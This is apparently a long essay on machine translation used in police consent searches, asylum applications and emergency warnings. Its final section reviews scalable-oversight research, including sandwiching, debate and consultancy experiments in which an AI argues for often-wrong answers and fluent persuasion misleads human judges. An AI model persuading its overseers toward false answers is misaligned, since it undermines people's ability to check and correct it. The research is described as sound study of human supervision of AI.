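The trooper remembered typing either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". Nobody had a record of what he typed or of the Spanish on the screen. An interpreter testified that Google Translate translated the first version as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* *Buscar* normally means to look for something rather than to search it, and Google Translate translated the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car." A second interpreter said this was not how a Spanish speaker would ask to search a car, so the driver would have had to guess what the trooper meant.

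A backtranslation would have exposed this error, unlike the one in "re-staging", because English uses different words for the two meanings. The trooper instead judged the translations by whether the driver's answers seemed "appropriate".

The driver may have worked out the real question from the pointing. According to the trooper, the driver also said not to steal his money, which suggests he knew the trooper was about to look inside the car. But he could have known that without realising he was allowed to refuse. He testified that he hadn't understood the trooper was asking for permission and hadn't believed he could stop the search.

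The audio recording supported the driver. Shortly before he agreed, the trooper asked whether he understood, and he said no. The trooper typed something else, and the driver answered, "Ah, okay. Yeah...yeah. Go. Yes." One of the interpreters counted nine times during the stop that he said he didn't understand. Without the typed questions, the judge couldn't tell what the driver had agreed to, and ruled that the prosecution had not proved consent.

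Prosecutors also argued that the evidence should be admitted because the mistake was Google's. American courts sometimes admit evidence from an illegal search if the officer reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. Prosecutors said an officer who speaks no Spanish can't check a human interpreter's words either. That is true, but an interpreter can notice that a driver is confused, ask the officer to clarify, and testify about it later.

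The judge rejected the argument and suppressed the drugs. He thought it might be reasonable to use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to get consent to an otherwise illegal search, especially when an officer has better options. His reasoning is much like the threshold rule, because a wrong translation does more harm when someone's rights depend on it. The trooper agreed that a live interpreter would have been more reliable, but testified that he hadn't known one was available.

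The evidence about the translation was weaker than the ruling might suggest. The interpreters were discussing a reconstruction, and nobody could be sure that the driver had seen the word *buscar*. They also overstated Google Translate's limits when they testified that it can't take context into account. It does use the rest of the sentence, but a five-word question gave it very little context.

### Why other judges accepted consent through an app

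The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit upheld a similar search in *United States v. Javier Alejandro Ceja-Torres* (2025). A Kentucky state trooper typed questions into Google Translate and showed the driver the Spanish translation, and the driver answered in English. When the trooper asked to search the car, the driver nodded, and the trooper found drugs.

The most important difference from the Kansas case is that the driver did not seem confused. The trial court believed the trooper's testimony that the two had talked at length without difficulty. The Sixth Circuit could overturn that finding only if it was clearly wrong, whereas the Kansas judge decided the facts himself. Another trial judge might have reached a different conclusion on the same evidence.

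The defence in Kentucky also had weaker evidence. Its screenshots showed Google Translate turning "search" into the Spanish word for "register", but it couldn't show that this had happened at the roadside. The judges called the concern hypothetical. Their opinion doesn't quote the Spanish question, so its wording remains uncertain. That uncertainty hurt the defence, whereas in Kansas it had hurt the prosecution.

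The judges reasoned that the driver would have looked confused if the trooper had seemed to be asking about registering the vehicle. This isn't convincing, because the trooper had stopped him partly for covering his registration sticker, so a question about registration would have seemed natural. The trooper also said it was obvious when Spanish speakers misunderstood Google Translate, but he would only have known about the obvious misunderstandings, unlike the unnoticed one about the allergy in Robertson and Díaz's role-play. On the other hand, the trooper had just asked about drugs and weapons, so a request to search the car was the likely next question.

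In *United States of America v. Adan Garcia-Garcia* (2020), judges on the Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit disagreed about the same kind of evidence. An investigator at an Omaha bus station used a phone app to ask a passenger, Adan Garcia-Garcia, for permission to search his *bolsa*, or bag. Garcia-Garcia said yes. He had a suitcase in the luggage area and a small cloth bag on the bus. The defence's language expert testified that *bolsa* would not usually mean a suitcase, although it could if the speaker pointed at one.

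Garcia-Garcia led the investigator outside and gestured towards the passenger area of the bus. The investigator stopped him, pointed to the suitcase and asked "*¿permite?*" ("may I?"). The investigator then opened the suitcase and found heroin. Two judges accepted the finding that Garcia-Garcia had responded to the question by raising his hands and nodding, but the third described him shaking his head in the same video.

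The majority upheld the search. The investigator had already used the word *bolsa* while pointing to the ticket for the suitcase, and the passenger had responded appropriately to all his questions through the app. The dissenting judge thought that pointing at a ticket printed in English would not have changed what *bolsa* meant to a Spanish speaker. After the arrest, the passenger said in broken English that he couldn't understand the app, and the investigator decided to get an interpreter.

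Under the rule it applied, the majority had to decide whether the investigator reasonably believed that the passenger had consented, not whether the passenger had really understood. A ruling that consent was valid therefore doesn't mean that the translation was right. The Eighth Circuit relied on a 2016 case in which another appeals court had upheld a search after an officer asked, "*¿Puedo buscar su coche?*", almost the same question as in Kansas. The officer and the driver were standing near the car, so the officer clearly didn't need to look for it.

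A Pennsylvania judge took a stricter view in a 2021 ruling, which the legal blog post *M.D.Pa.: Google Translate is not constitutionally sufficient to attempt to get consent* quotes at length. The transcript suggested that Google Translate had turned the officer's request into a statement that he would like to search the car, which a driver could easily take as an order. Some of the app's other translations were nonsense. The judge refused to assume that the app had translated the search request accurately just because it worked well in general: "It need only fail once to obviate a suspect's consent." The search was still legal on another ground.

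| State and year of ruling | Disputed Spanish | Signs of trouble | Consent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kansas, 2018 | *buscar* | Driver said nine times that he didn't understand | Rejected |
| Nebraska, 2020 | *bolsa* | Passenger headed for a different bag | Upheld, 2–1 |
| Pennsylvania, 2021 | *registrar* | App produced nonsense at times | Rejected |
| Kentucky, 2025 | Not quoted | None, according to the trooper | Upheld |

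### Consent forms and better records

The Pennsylvania judge said that when no interpreter is available, the "gold standard" is an accurately translated consent form that the driver reads and signs. Someone can check the form's translation in advance, as with a phrase library.

Prepared wording can still be ambiguous. In *United States v. Enrique Martinez* (Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2024), an Alabama officer used Google Translate to ask about a driver's travels but asked for consent to search in Spanish he had learned in training: "*¿Me permite registrar vehiculo?*" Google Translate renders this as "Allow vehicle registration?" A court interpreter testified that *revisar* was the more usual verb for a search. A colleague in Cuba, the driver's home country, had told the interpreter that nobody there would understand *registrar* in that sense. But a customs officer who had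 made more than a thousand such requests couldn't remember anyone misunderstanding the verb, and the US Drug Enforcement Administration uses it on its Spanish consent form.

The court was concerned about the word *registrar* but upheld the search because the meaning was clear in context. A backtranslation would have warned the officer about the word, but even people who knew Spanish well disagreed about whether the warning was justified.

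Officers could settle part of this kind of dispute by saving what they typed and what the app displayed. A screenshot would have shown what the Kansas driver read. To check that he understood it, the trooper could have asked him to explain what was about to happen and whether he could say no.

Refusing to use any translation can be worse than using an app. In *State v. Arce* (Ohio Court of Appeals, 2025), a Spanish-speaking driver repeatedly held out his phone so that the person on the line could interpret. The officer declined and asked in English, "You're good if we look?" When the driver said "Excuse me?", she rephrased the question as a statement, and he shrugged and said, "No problem." The court upheld the suppression of the evidence, which included cocaine. After the search, the officer had found an interpreter by phone to read the driver his rights, so she could probably have found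 one before it.

### Courts and police as blind readers

The officers in these searches were blind senders, but courts and police can also be blind readers. In *Super Express USA Publishing Corp. v. Spring Publishing Corp* (2017), a federal court in New York used Google Translate to read evidence in Polish. Knaub (2017) reported in *Polish-American Daily Ripped Off Polish Papers, Says Judge* that the judge ruled that a Polish-language newspaper had infringed other Polish newspapers' copyright, but refused to decide many other claims in the plaintiffs' favour.

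The plaintiffs had not supplied English translations of their Polish documents, so the court used Google Translate "in order to confirm certain statements", according to a passage quoted in *Understanding the societal impacts of machine translation* (Vieira, O'Hagan and O'Sullivan, 2020). The passage doesn't identify the statements or mention anyone who could read Polish checking the output.

Using machine translation to check a claim about a document is safer than using it to read the document from scratch. If a lawyer's account of a Polish page matches the machine translation, the two are unlikely to contain the same mistake. But the match means little if the lawyer also used Google Translate. If they differ, the court can't tell which is wrong. The defendant published a newspaper in Polish, so it was well placed to object to a bad translation, provided it knew which passages the court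 had translated.

Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker in October 2017 after he wrote "good morning" on Facebook, which translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. A police spokeswoman confirmed that officers had arrested him on suspicion of incitement and released him soon afterwards, according to The Times of Israel's *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for ‘good morning’ Facebook post* (2017).

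Many of the other details come from the newspaper Haaretz. Police would neither confirm nor deny its report, according to Inquirer's *Mistranslated ‘good morning’ FB post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). Haaretz reported that no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest (quoted in *"Good morning" considered dangerous* on the linguistics blog Language Log).

The post included a photo of the man leaning against a bulldozer. Privacy International's *Facebook auto-translation AI error results in Palestinian man's arrest* points out that attackers had used similar bulldozers to run people over, so the photo probably made the mistranslation more believable. An officer who read Arabic could have corrected it in seconds, but police questioned the man for several hours. Facebook apologised for the error.

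Even a very rare error is a serious problem when police are looking for something equally rare. Suppose police use MT to screen 100,000 posts, ten of which are real threats. If it translates all ten correctly but turns one harmless post in 10,000 into a threat, police will see about 20 apparent threats, and about half of them will be mistranslations. These numbers are invented, but they show why a system that almost never makes this error can still be a poor basis for an arrest. A human translator could check the 20 apparent threats without reading the other posts.

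### A witness letter translated by ChatGPT

In *AA v SOSHD*, the barrister Lee (2026) describes an asylum appeal that a British immigration tribunal decided on 5 October 2026. A witness known as YR had written a letter saying that he knew the appellant from political activity in Egypt and that the appellant belonged to the Muslim Brotherhood. YR told the judge that he had written the letter with someone's help and that his daughter had translated it into English.

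The judge then noticed an odd sentence at the end of the letter, which looked like a chatbot's offer to its user. It began, "If you would like it adapted to a formal affidavit format", and offered to adjust the text. When the judge asked about AI, YR said that he had written the letter himself in Arabic and used ChatGPT to translate it. He had then asked his daughter to compare the two versions to check that they meant the same thing. The judge said it was unfortunate that the tribunal, rather than the solicitors who filed the letter, had noticed this.

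The daughter's comparison was a check that most people who rely on MT don't have. But the quoted parts of the decision contain only YR's account of it. They don't show how well the daughter knew both languages, how carefully she compared the versions, or whether an independent translator ever compared them. The letter also had no Statement of Truth, a witness's formal declaration that what they have written is true.

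The leftover sentence gives some reason to doubt the check, because it presumably had no counterpart in the Arabic and a line-by-line comparison should have found it. The daughter may have overlooked it, thought it harmless, or compared an earlier copy. The sentence was also an offer of "more neutral wording", so ChatGPT may have polished the letter as well as translating it. None of this shows that the translation was wrong.

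The advocate who challenged YR's evidence objected that it went further than the appellant's own account, but nobody argued that the translation made the letter less reliable. A translation that made the appellant's role sound more important is one of several possible explanations for the difference. The simplest way to rule this out would have been to have an interpreter read the Arabic sentence about that role. YR was giving evidence in person, so the judge could at least ask him about the letter directly.

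### What courts allow

In a 2020 review, Vieira and colleagues found few official rules on MT in court. New Mexico, which lets people who don't speak English serve on juries, had issued guidelines against using unedited MT for court proceedings or exhibits. Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board did not accept machine translations and had rejected documents for that reason. The United States had no federal guidelines for verifying the qualifications of people who translate documents for its courts. Some of these rules may have changed since.

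Under the American rulings on consent, officers may use an app for simple questions, but if they rely on it for consent, prosecutors need good evidence that the person understood. In Britain, *AA* suggests a modest standard. The judge did not dismiss the letter simply because ChatGPT had translated it, but clearly expected solicitors to check documents before filing them. This tribunal's decisions don't bind other judges, so another judge could be stricter.

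The case for requiring human review is strongest when someone may lose their freedom or the right to stay in a country. Lawyers who can't read the original can't vouch for a machine translation, and may fail in their duty to a client by relying on one. Judges are no better placed to spot an error in a translation that reads fluently. They may assume that the lawyers have already checked it, as someone reading the letter in *AA* could easily have assumed.

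But a strict rule can keep people who can't pay for a translator from getting legal help. Vieira and colleagues warn that the risks of MT could lead lawyers to turn away clients who need translations. Police have a similar problem at the roadside. Grosdidier (2019), in *Google Translate Might Not Always be the Best Way*, notes that officers can't expect to call in interpreters on demand. The Ohio case shows that some officers can reach an interpreter by phone. The Kansas trooper didn't know he had that option, so better training might reduce the need for MT.

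When the two sides in a lawsuit exchange evidence before trial, lawyers run large collections of foreign-language documents through machine translation to find the relevant ones, then pay for professional translations of those they want to submit. This makes good use of a limited budget, but a mistranslation can make an important page look irrelevant, and then no translator will see it. Lawyers could estimate how often this happens by having a translator read a random sample of the rejected pages.

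Courts can also draw unfair conclusions from the fact that someone used MT. Vieira and colleagues describe two Canadian immigration cases in which a couple's reliance on MT counted as a sign that their relationship might not be genuine. In one case, officials reasoned that the applicant had made too little effort to learn English. People who expect to be judged this way have a reason to hide their use of MT, which makes it harder for a court to find out which translations need checking.

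### Why these cases can't give an error rate

Courts normally examine a translation only if the case reaches them and someone challenges it. Suppose police use an app to ask 10,000 drivers for consent to a search. All of them agree, but 500 (5%) misunderstood the question. Police find something illegal in 10% of the cars, at the same rate for drivers who understood and those who didn't, and charge those drivers. Defence lawyers challenge the translation for 80% of the charged drivers who misunderstood and 10% of those who understood.

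| | Misunderstood | Understood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed to a search | 500 | 9,500 |
| Faced charges | 50 | 950 |
| Challenged the translation | 40 | 95 |

With these invented numbers, courts would hear 135 disputes, and the driver would have misunderstood in 30% of them, six times the true rate. But 450 of the 500 misunderstandings would never reach a court, because police found nothing and let the driver go. Disputed cases can therefore exaggerate how often translations fail while leaving out most of the failures.

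The proportion of searches that judges uphold is no better a guide to accuracy, because judges often ask whether the officer acted reasonably, and appeals courts mostly accept the trial court's findings. Every American consent case described here involved Spanish, so these cases provide little evidence about drivers who speak languages that MT handles worse, such as Somali.

The cases show how a translation can go wrong in ways an officer wouldn't notice. A request to search can become a request to find, a question can become a statement, or permission to open one bag can become permission to open another. To learn how often this happens, a police force could save every translated request for consent and have interpreters review a random sample, including stops where officers found nothing.

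## Field reports from refugee aid and disaster response

Aid organisations often work in languages such as Pashto, Dari and Tigrinya, where machine translation has had far less text to learn from. Few people are free to check the output, whereas an American police force could easily find interpreters to check its Spanish translations. According to Rest of World's news report *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims* (2023), requests for Afghan languages at Tarjimly, a nonprofit that connects refugees with volunteer translators, rose fourfold in 2022. In a flood or an epidemic, there may be no time to look for a translator.

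People who receive a bad translation may also be afraid to complain. In an asylum centre, for example, residents depend on the staff who send them messages to provide beds and meals. Mistakes in public posts are easier to catch than mistakes in a letter to one family, because more people who know the language see them. In April 2023 the German embassy to Afghanistan posted a tweet in Pashto condemning the Taliban's ban on women working. Pashto speakers mocked it, some saying that not one sentence was legible, and the embassy deleted it.

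Refugees sometimes have good reasons to prefer an app to an interpreter. Pym, Ayvazyan and Prioleau (2022), in *Should raw machine translation be used for public-health information?*, note that many asylum seekers come from countries where officials may be biased or even act as spies. An app lets them decide what to say and seems more private, but text sent online could reach the country they fled. Orrego-Carmona and colleagues report this worry from Swiss research.

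### Errors in asylum applications

The ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group, points out that asylum applicants in the United States must complete their application entirely in English. Applicants who use machine translation because they don't know English can't read the translation they submit, and the officials who read it usually can't read the original.

In the best-known error, an automatic translation tool changed "I" to "we" in the written statement of a Pashto-speaking woman who had fled Afghanistan. She had said in her interviews that she went through a particular event alone, but the statement seemed to mention other people, and a US court denied her claim because the two accounts didn't match. Uma Mirkhail, a translator with the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation, found the error when she went over the documents in 2020 and later told Rest of World about the case.

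Respond Crisis Translation's *The Guardian on Respond's language rights interventions* describes another case, in which a woman said she had been abused by *mi jefe*, a colloquial term some Spanish speakers use for their father. The translation had "my boss", which also makes sense in an account of abuse, and she was at first denied asylum.

A Brazilian man known as Carlos, who cannot read, filled out his papers in a Californian detention centre by speaking into a tablet with a translation app. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported in 2023 that the form gave the wrong city and state and had sentences reversed. Samara Zuza, the Respond translator who later helped him, believes his first attempts to win release failed because of these errors. Carlos could not have checked even the Portuguese text that the app produced from his speech. He might have caught the wrong city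 if he had known to have the app read a backtranslation aloud.

Translation tools have particular trouble with the words Afghan applicants use for people. Muhammed Yaseen, another Respond translator, told Rest of World that the tools he tried couldn't translate some Dari dialects' terms for relatives or military ranks. A former soldier who worked with American forces may need to state his rank to show why the Taliban would look for him. Google Translate didn't recognise Dari at the time, according to Futurism.

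### How one wrong word becomes a contradiction

An asylum seeker often has little proof beyond her own account, so officials compare what she said on different occasions. Suppose she tells an interviewer that armed men came in March, but the machine translation of her written statement gives the month as May. The official sees two fluent English sentences that disagree and cannot tell from them whether she changed her story or the month was mistranslated.

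The longer a statement is, the more likely machine translation is to get at least one detail wrong. Suppose a statement has 50 details that an official could compare with an interview, such as dates, names and who was present. If each has a 99% chance of being translated correctly, there is about a 39% chance that at least one is wrong (1 − 0.99⁵⁰, assuming independent errors). Even if the rest of the statement is accurate, an official looking for contradictions could find that error.

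Machine translation also makes a contradiction weaker evidence of lying. Suppose, hypothetically, that 60% of invented accounts contradict themselves, and 10% of true ones do, because frightened people misremember. A contradiction is then six times as likely in an invented account. If machine translation adds a false contradiction to 40% of all accounts, 76% of invented accounts and 46% of true ones will contain at least one. The ratio falls from six to about 1.7, and an official who still treats a contradiction as equally strong evidence will reject many honest people.

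Officials can allow for this only if they know that a machine translated the statement. In the British appeal over the Egyptian witness's letter, a stray sentence from ChatGPT revealed the machine translation. Applicants could protect themselves by keeping the original and labelling the translation as machine-made, so that an interpreter can read out any disputed sentence at the hearing.

The same problem has come up in Britain. Orrego-Carmona and colleagues summarise a 2024 study by Giustini of women seeking asylum there after written questionnaires had replaced some interpreted interviews. The women had to rely on MT or informal help to fill in the questionnaires, and differences between the machine translations and later interviews raised doubts about the women's credibility. This is useful support because it comes from academic research rather than a translation provider.

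### How far the asylum reports can be trusted

All three American cases come from people at Respond Crisis Translation, which has an interest in the matter because, as it complains in *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims*, translators are losing their jobs to AI. The cases could still be accurate, and few people are better placed to find such errors than translators who help with appeals. But these translators mostly see applications that have already gone wrong. Rest of World also doesn't name the tool that changed "I" to "we" or quote the Pashto, so readers can't rule out that a person introduced the error.

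Press coverage makes the evidence look larger than it is. The reporter repeated the point about military ranks on PBS, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, retold the story of the pronoun. Yaseen told Rest of World that he would expect at least 40% of asylum decisions to be wrong if people relied on machines. Months later, Respond's founder, Ariel Koren, told Context that a translator in the group had estimated that MT had caused problems in 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on. Neither figure is a count of cases, and if both came from the same translator, a forecast of wrong decisions had become an estimate of past problems.

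Nobody knows how many asylum applications in the United States involve MT, let alone how many fail because of it. The literature reviews that İlkılıç and colleagues discuss found that published evidence on MT in public services was sparse and often anecdotal. Respond had translated more than 13,000 asylum applications by 2023, and says it is building a platform to track denials caused by mistranslation. A count of those denials would be more informative than another striking case, especially alongside a count of machine-translated applications that succeeded.

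### Whether people trust a translated warning

Studies of emergency messages have measured more, but with small groups. In *Comprehension and Trust in Crises*, Rossetti, O'Brien and Cadwell (2020) showed 61 native Italian speakers advice from an Irish website on preparing for floods. Each person read one or two messages in English and two or four in Italian. The researchers told participants that Google Translate had produced all the Italian and that a native speaker had corrected only half of it. In fact, one of the researchers had corrected every Italian message, partly because circulating safety advice with errors seemed risky.

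Most participants lived in English-speaking countries and knew English very well. The 13 who lived in Italy knew less, so they were more like the people who need a translation. They gave these average ratings, from 1 to 4:

| | English | Italian, labelled uncorrected | Italian, labelled corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How easy to understand | 2.71 | 3.18 | 3.29 |
| Trust in the message | 2.88 | 3.12 | 2.94 |
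| Likely to follow it | 3.00 | 2.94 | 2.76 |

These readers found the Italian easier but said they were slightly less likely to follow it. Rossetti and colleagues suggest that English may have sounded more authoritative. None of the differences they tested was statistically significant. Each message also always appeared with the same label, so people may have found some of the advice more sensible.

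The study can't show how people react to raw machine translation, because participants saw only translations that a human had edited. It does suggest that labeling a good message as machine-translated doesn't necessarily put readers off. One participant found a message clear but added that "it's obvious that it's a raw translation", although it had been edited.

Participants often said they would follow a message because it was reasonable or helpful, or because it came from emergency managers. These are sensible ways to judge a warning, but they are little evidence that it was translated correctly. A mistranslated instruction can also seem reasonable, and an official sender gives it authority. Pym and colleagues found this attitude in a study of 19 people. A Japanese-speaking student who noticed contradictions in a machine-translated health page blamed her own language skills, saying, "I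 trust it because it is from the government."

### The Catalan health pages

That page came from the Catalan health service, which published its COVID-19 information in Catalan and used uncorrected Google Translate output for the Spanish, English and French versions. Pym and colleagues examined the vaccination pages in 2021 and 2022. They found the translations surprisingly readable and thought people could understand almost all the basic information correctly. They collected examples of errors but did not calculate an error rate.

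| Meaning of the Catalan | English on the page |
| --- | --- |
| Booster dose | "Record dose" |
| If you are in quarantine | "If you are in your forties" |
| Hand gel dispensers | "Hydroalcoholic ice dispensers" |
| Deal with the health system remotely | "Make arrangements in person" |
| A child with COVID-19 can't be vaccinated | If your child has COVID-19, "you cannot be vaccinated" |

Readers will probably notice that the first three are wrong, though someone looking for a booster may not recognise it in "record dose". The last two are more dangerous because they are plausible. One could send an infectious person to a clinic, and the other could keep a healthy parent from getting vaccinated.

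The site warned readers that its translations might contain errors, but Google Translate had mistranslated the warning. English readers saw a warning that Google had produced the "Catalan language versions" of the site, when Google had produced every version except the Catalan one.

Rewriting the Catalan source text more clearly fixed many of the translation errors. When Pym and colleagues replaced the phrase for "not in person" with one for "online", the English and French translations were correct. Rewriting the source takes longer than correcting one translation, but a single change can improve the translations into every language. The researchers could see which wording worked because they could read the output. A Catalan official writing for Pashto speakers without knowing Pashto would have to guess or use a backtranslation.

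The site also had a vaccination guide that a human had translated well, but it dated from October 2021 and still didn't mention boosters in June 2022. The machine-translated pages were up to date, though they called boosters by the wrong name. Someone who read only the human translation would have missed the advice on boosters.

### Tools for reception centres

Reception centres send many short, repetitive messages, which are easier to prepare for than personal histories. *Machine Translation to Inform Asylum Seekers* (Macken, van Hest and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for centres in Belgium. Staff write a message in Dutch, French or English and choose who should get it, such as everyone on the second floor. The platform translates the message into each recipient's preferred language and sends it on WhatsApp.

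The team visited four centres and collected about 400 typical messages on topics like hygiene, appointments and opening hours. An agency translated 200 of them into 14 languages, including Pashto, Somali and Tigrinya. The team then loaded half of these translations into ModernMT, a commercial system that adapts to examples, and tested it on the other half. The examples improved its scores in every language except Georgian. The adapted version beat Google Translate and Microsoft Translator in nine of the 14 languages, and the team chose it for the platform.

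These scores measure how closely the characters in a machine translation match those in a human one. A message with the wrong day could still score well, because nearly every character would match. The team had wanted to use newer measures that compare meaning better, but some didn't support Tigrinya and others hadn't been tested enough.

Orrego-Carmona and colleagues report that staff and residents gave positive feedback on a later pilot in seven centres, with 17 languages. Residents may hesitate to criticise the people who house them, so this is weaker evidence than a test of whether they turned up at the right time. The developers also warned that some residents have no smartphone or can't read, and that centres might come to rely on the platform for more than simple practical messages. A mistake in a message about a transfer to another centre matters much more than one in a message about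 laundry hours.

Another approach is to recruit more checkers. For *More than Tweets*, Cadwell, O'Brien and DeLuca worked with the charity Translators without Borders on a French-to-Swahili system trained on crisis texts. In a small study in Kenya, people who spoke both languages but had never corrected machine translations edited the system's output. Volunteers like these could catch a reversed instruction even if they couldn't produce polished Swahili.

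Some organisations now use chatbots to answer refugees' questions rather than to translate other people's words. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports a 2025 study with the research group Taraaz, in which eight linguists carried out 655 evaluations of answers from three models in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Sorani Kurdish. The answers were consistently less accurate and less useful than those in English, with the largest gaps in Kurdish and Pashto. One Farsi answer advised a political refugee to contact the Iranian embassy, which would be dangerous advice however well the Farsi was written.

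The team also had a Gemini model judge the answers. It flagged problems of tone and empathy in 159 cases, while the linguists flagged 241. The linguists often marked themselves "unsure" whether an answer was fair, but the model never did. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were among those tested, so the gap may have narrowed. An aid worker who can't read Pashto still shouldn't take an AI judge's confidence as a sign that it is right.

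### When to send an imperfect warning

Withholding a translation can also do harm. Rossetti and colleagues cite earlier research that found misunderstandings caused by a lack of translation have often led to deaths in disasters. Orrego-Carmona and colleagues surveyed organisations in the English West Midlands, nearly all of which served immigrants or asylum seekers. Of the 40 respondents who said how their organisation translated its website, 17 said it published in only one language. Six respondents from charities said theirs used uncorrected MT for legal content, so the sector may be too cautious with some texts and not cautious enough with others.

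Under the threshold rule, p > h/(h + b), the same translation system can be good enough for a warning but not for an asylum statement. Suppose a machine translation into Pashto has a 70% chance of being right in either case. The values of b and h are invented.

| | Evacuation notice | Asylum statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time available | Two hours | Six weeks |
| Alternative | A notice in English | A human translation next week |
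| Benefit if right (b) | 60 | 2 |
| Harm if wrong (h) | 20 | 98 |
| Chance of being right needed | 25% | 98% |
| Expected value at 70% | 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 20 = 36 | 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 98 = −28 |

The town should send the machine-translated notice, because a correct translation could get families out of their homes in time, and many incorrect ones would leave them little worse off than a notice they couldn't read. The applicant should wait, because using machine translation would save her only a few days and could lose her the case.

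Both answers depend on the alternatives. If the statement is due tomorrow and missing the deadline would end her claim, b might rise to 80 and h fall to 20, so a 20% chance would be enough. She should then file the translation, label it clearly as machine translation, and send a corrected version as soon as she can.

The notice is also less safe if the likely errors are dangerous. A translation that sends people across a flooding bridge is much worse than no translation. If such an error raised h to 120, the translation would need a 67% chance of being right, and 70% would barely be enough. The town can lower h by adding a map and keeping the English on the notice, so that a bilingual neighbour can spot a mistake.

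A mass warning carries the same risk as a mistranslated discharge template. If the town sends one text to 500 Pashto-speaking households, there is a 30% chance that all 500 will get a bad translation, and neighbours won't discover the error by comparing messages because the messages will match. Towns that flood regularly can have someone translate the standard warnings in advance.

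## What translation users teach about oversight by non-experts

An official who sends out a Pashto warning she can't read and a shop owner who puts an AI-written booking system on her website both have to approve work they lack the skill to judge. AI safety researchers study this problem under the name scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that are better at a task than their supervisors. Their experiments help show which findings about translation also apply to code, legal drafts and proofs.

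### Experiments that leave the experts out

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another. The weaker group then tries to get expert-quality work from the model without help from the experts. One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French, supervised by people who are fluent in one language and have at most a dictionary for the other.

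Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Participants answered multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was often wrong. Some questions came from specialised exams, and others were about stories of around 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to read. The researchers used an existing answer key in place of the experts.

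| | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The results look encouraging, but they come from only four people per task. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group who had beaten the model without help. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, whereas a doctor who hands over a Chinese discharge sheet may never find out whether it was correct.

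Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on exam questions when they exchanged more than one message with the chatbot. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that people did well partly by answering the questions they knew and accepting the chatbot's answers to the rest. A doctor who knows no Chinese can't use this strategy, because they can't translate any of the text themselves.

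Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on questions that few participants could answer alone, about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5, knowing that it was usually but not always right. They got 71% right, while the model alone got 75%. In the second, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answers to 48 questions and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. They got 73% to 74% right, while GPT-4 alone got 75%. In both experiments, people would have done slightly better by accepting every answer.

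### Polish misleads

People who read a fluent translation often miss that its meaning is wrong. A persuasive argument can likewise keep them from noticing errors in advice or a legal draft. Researchers test this with a setup called consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer that is typically wrong in half the cases. Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger models, and so became less accurate. Some participants in Bowman and colleagues' study also accepted false claims that sounded confident and plausible.

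Code differs from translation because the user can run it. If a polished booking page double-books a table, the shop owner can find out by making two test bookings. She is much less likely to notice that the page exposes customers' addresses to anyone who knows where to look.

Software that checks formal proofs tests whether each step follows from the rules, so polished writing doesn't affect the result. But the user still has to confirm that the theorem proved is the one she wanted. If she can't read the formal language, she needs someone to translate it, and a fluent but inaccurate translation can still mislead her.

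### A check can raise confidence without raising accuracy

Backtranslation made people more confident in their Czech and Estonian messages without improving the messages. Similarly, Recchia and colleagues found that freelancers became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. A wrong answer can contain several true statements, and someone who confirms those may feel that they have confirmed the conclusion.

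Ten other people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and also got 73% right on average. Two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers, and two scored lower than almost all the freelancers. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the answers was useless, but the result gives little reason to think it helped.

Merely providing information about a system can increase trust in it, and Deng and colleagues cite evidence that this happens even when the information indicates that the system may be wrong. A shop owner might therefore feel reassured by a long security report on her booking system without understanding the warnings in it.

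### Material for comparison can beat a verdict

In the experiment on Spanish translations, backtranslations and question-answer tables improved decisions about twice as much as highlights and explanations. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, found a similar pattern in fact-checking. They asked people to judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's language model, Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%.

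People did better than the fact-checker on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, getting 71.3% right against its 60.5%. Using human ratings for just those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters could see the fact-checker's search results and quotations but not its conclusions. Showing people its verdicts and confidence led them to rely on it too much. The best aid may change with experience, however. As raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and aids that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate.

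Debate also gives people something to compare. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known topics in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. They arranged the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

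Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after the debate, or from 38 to 53 correct answers among 92 people. With a single AI adviser assigned to argue one side, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell slightly to 60.0%.

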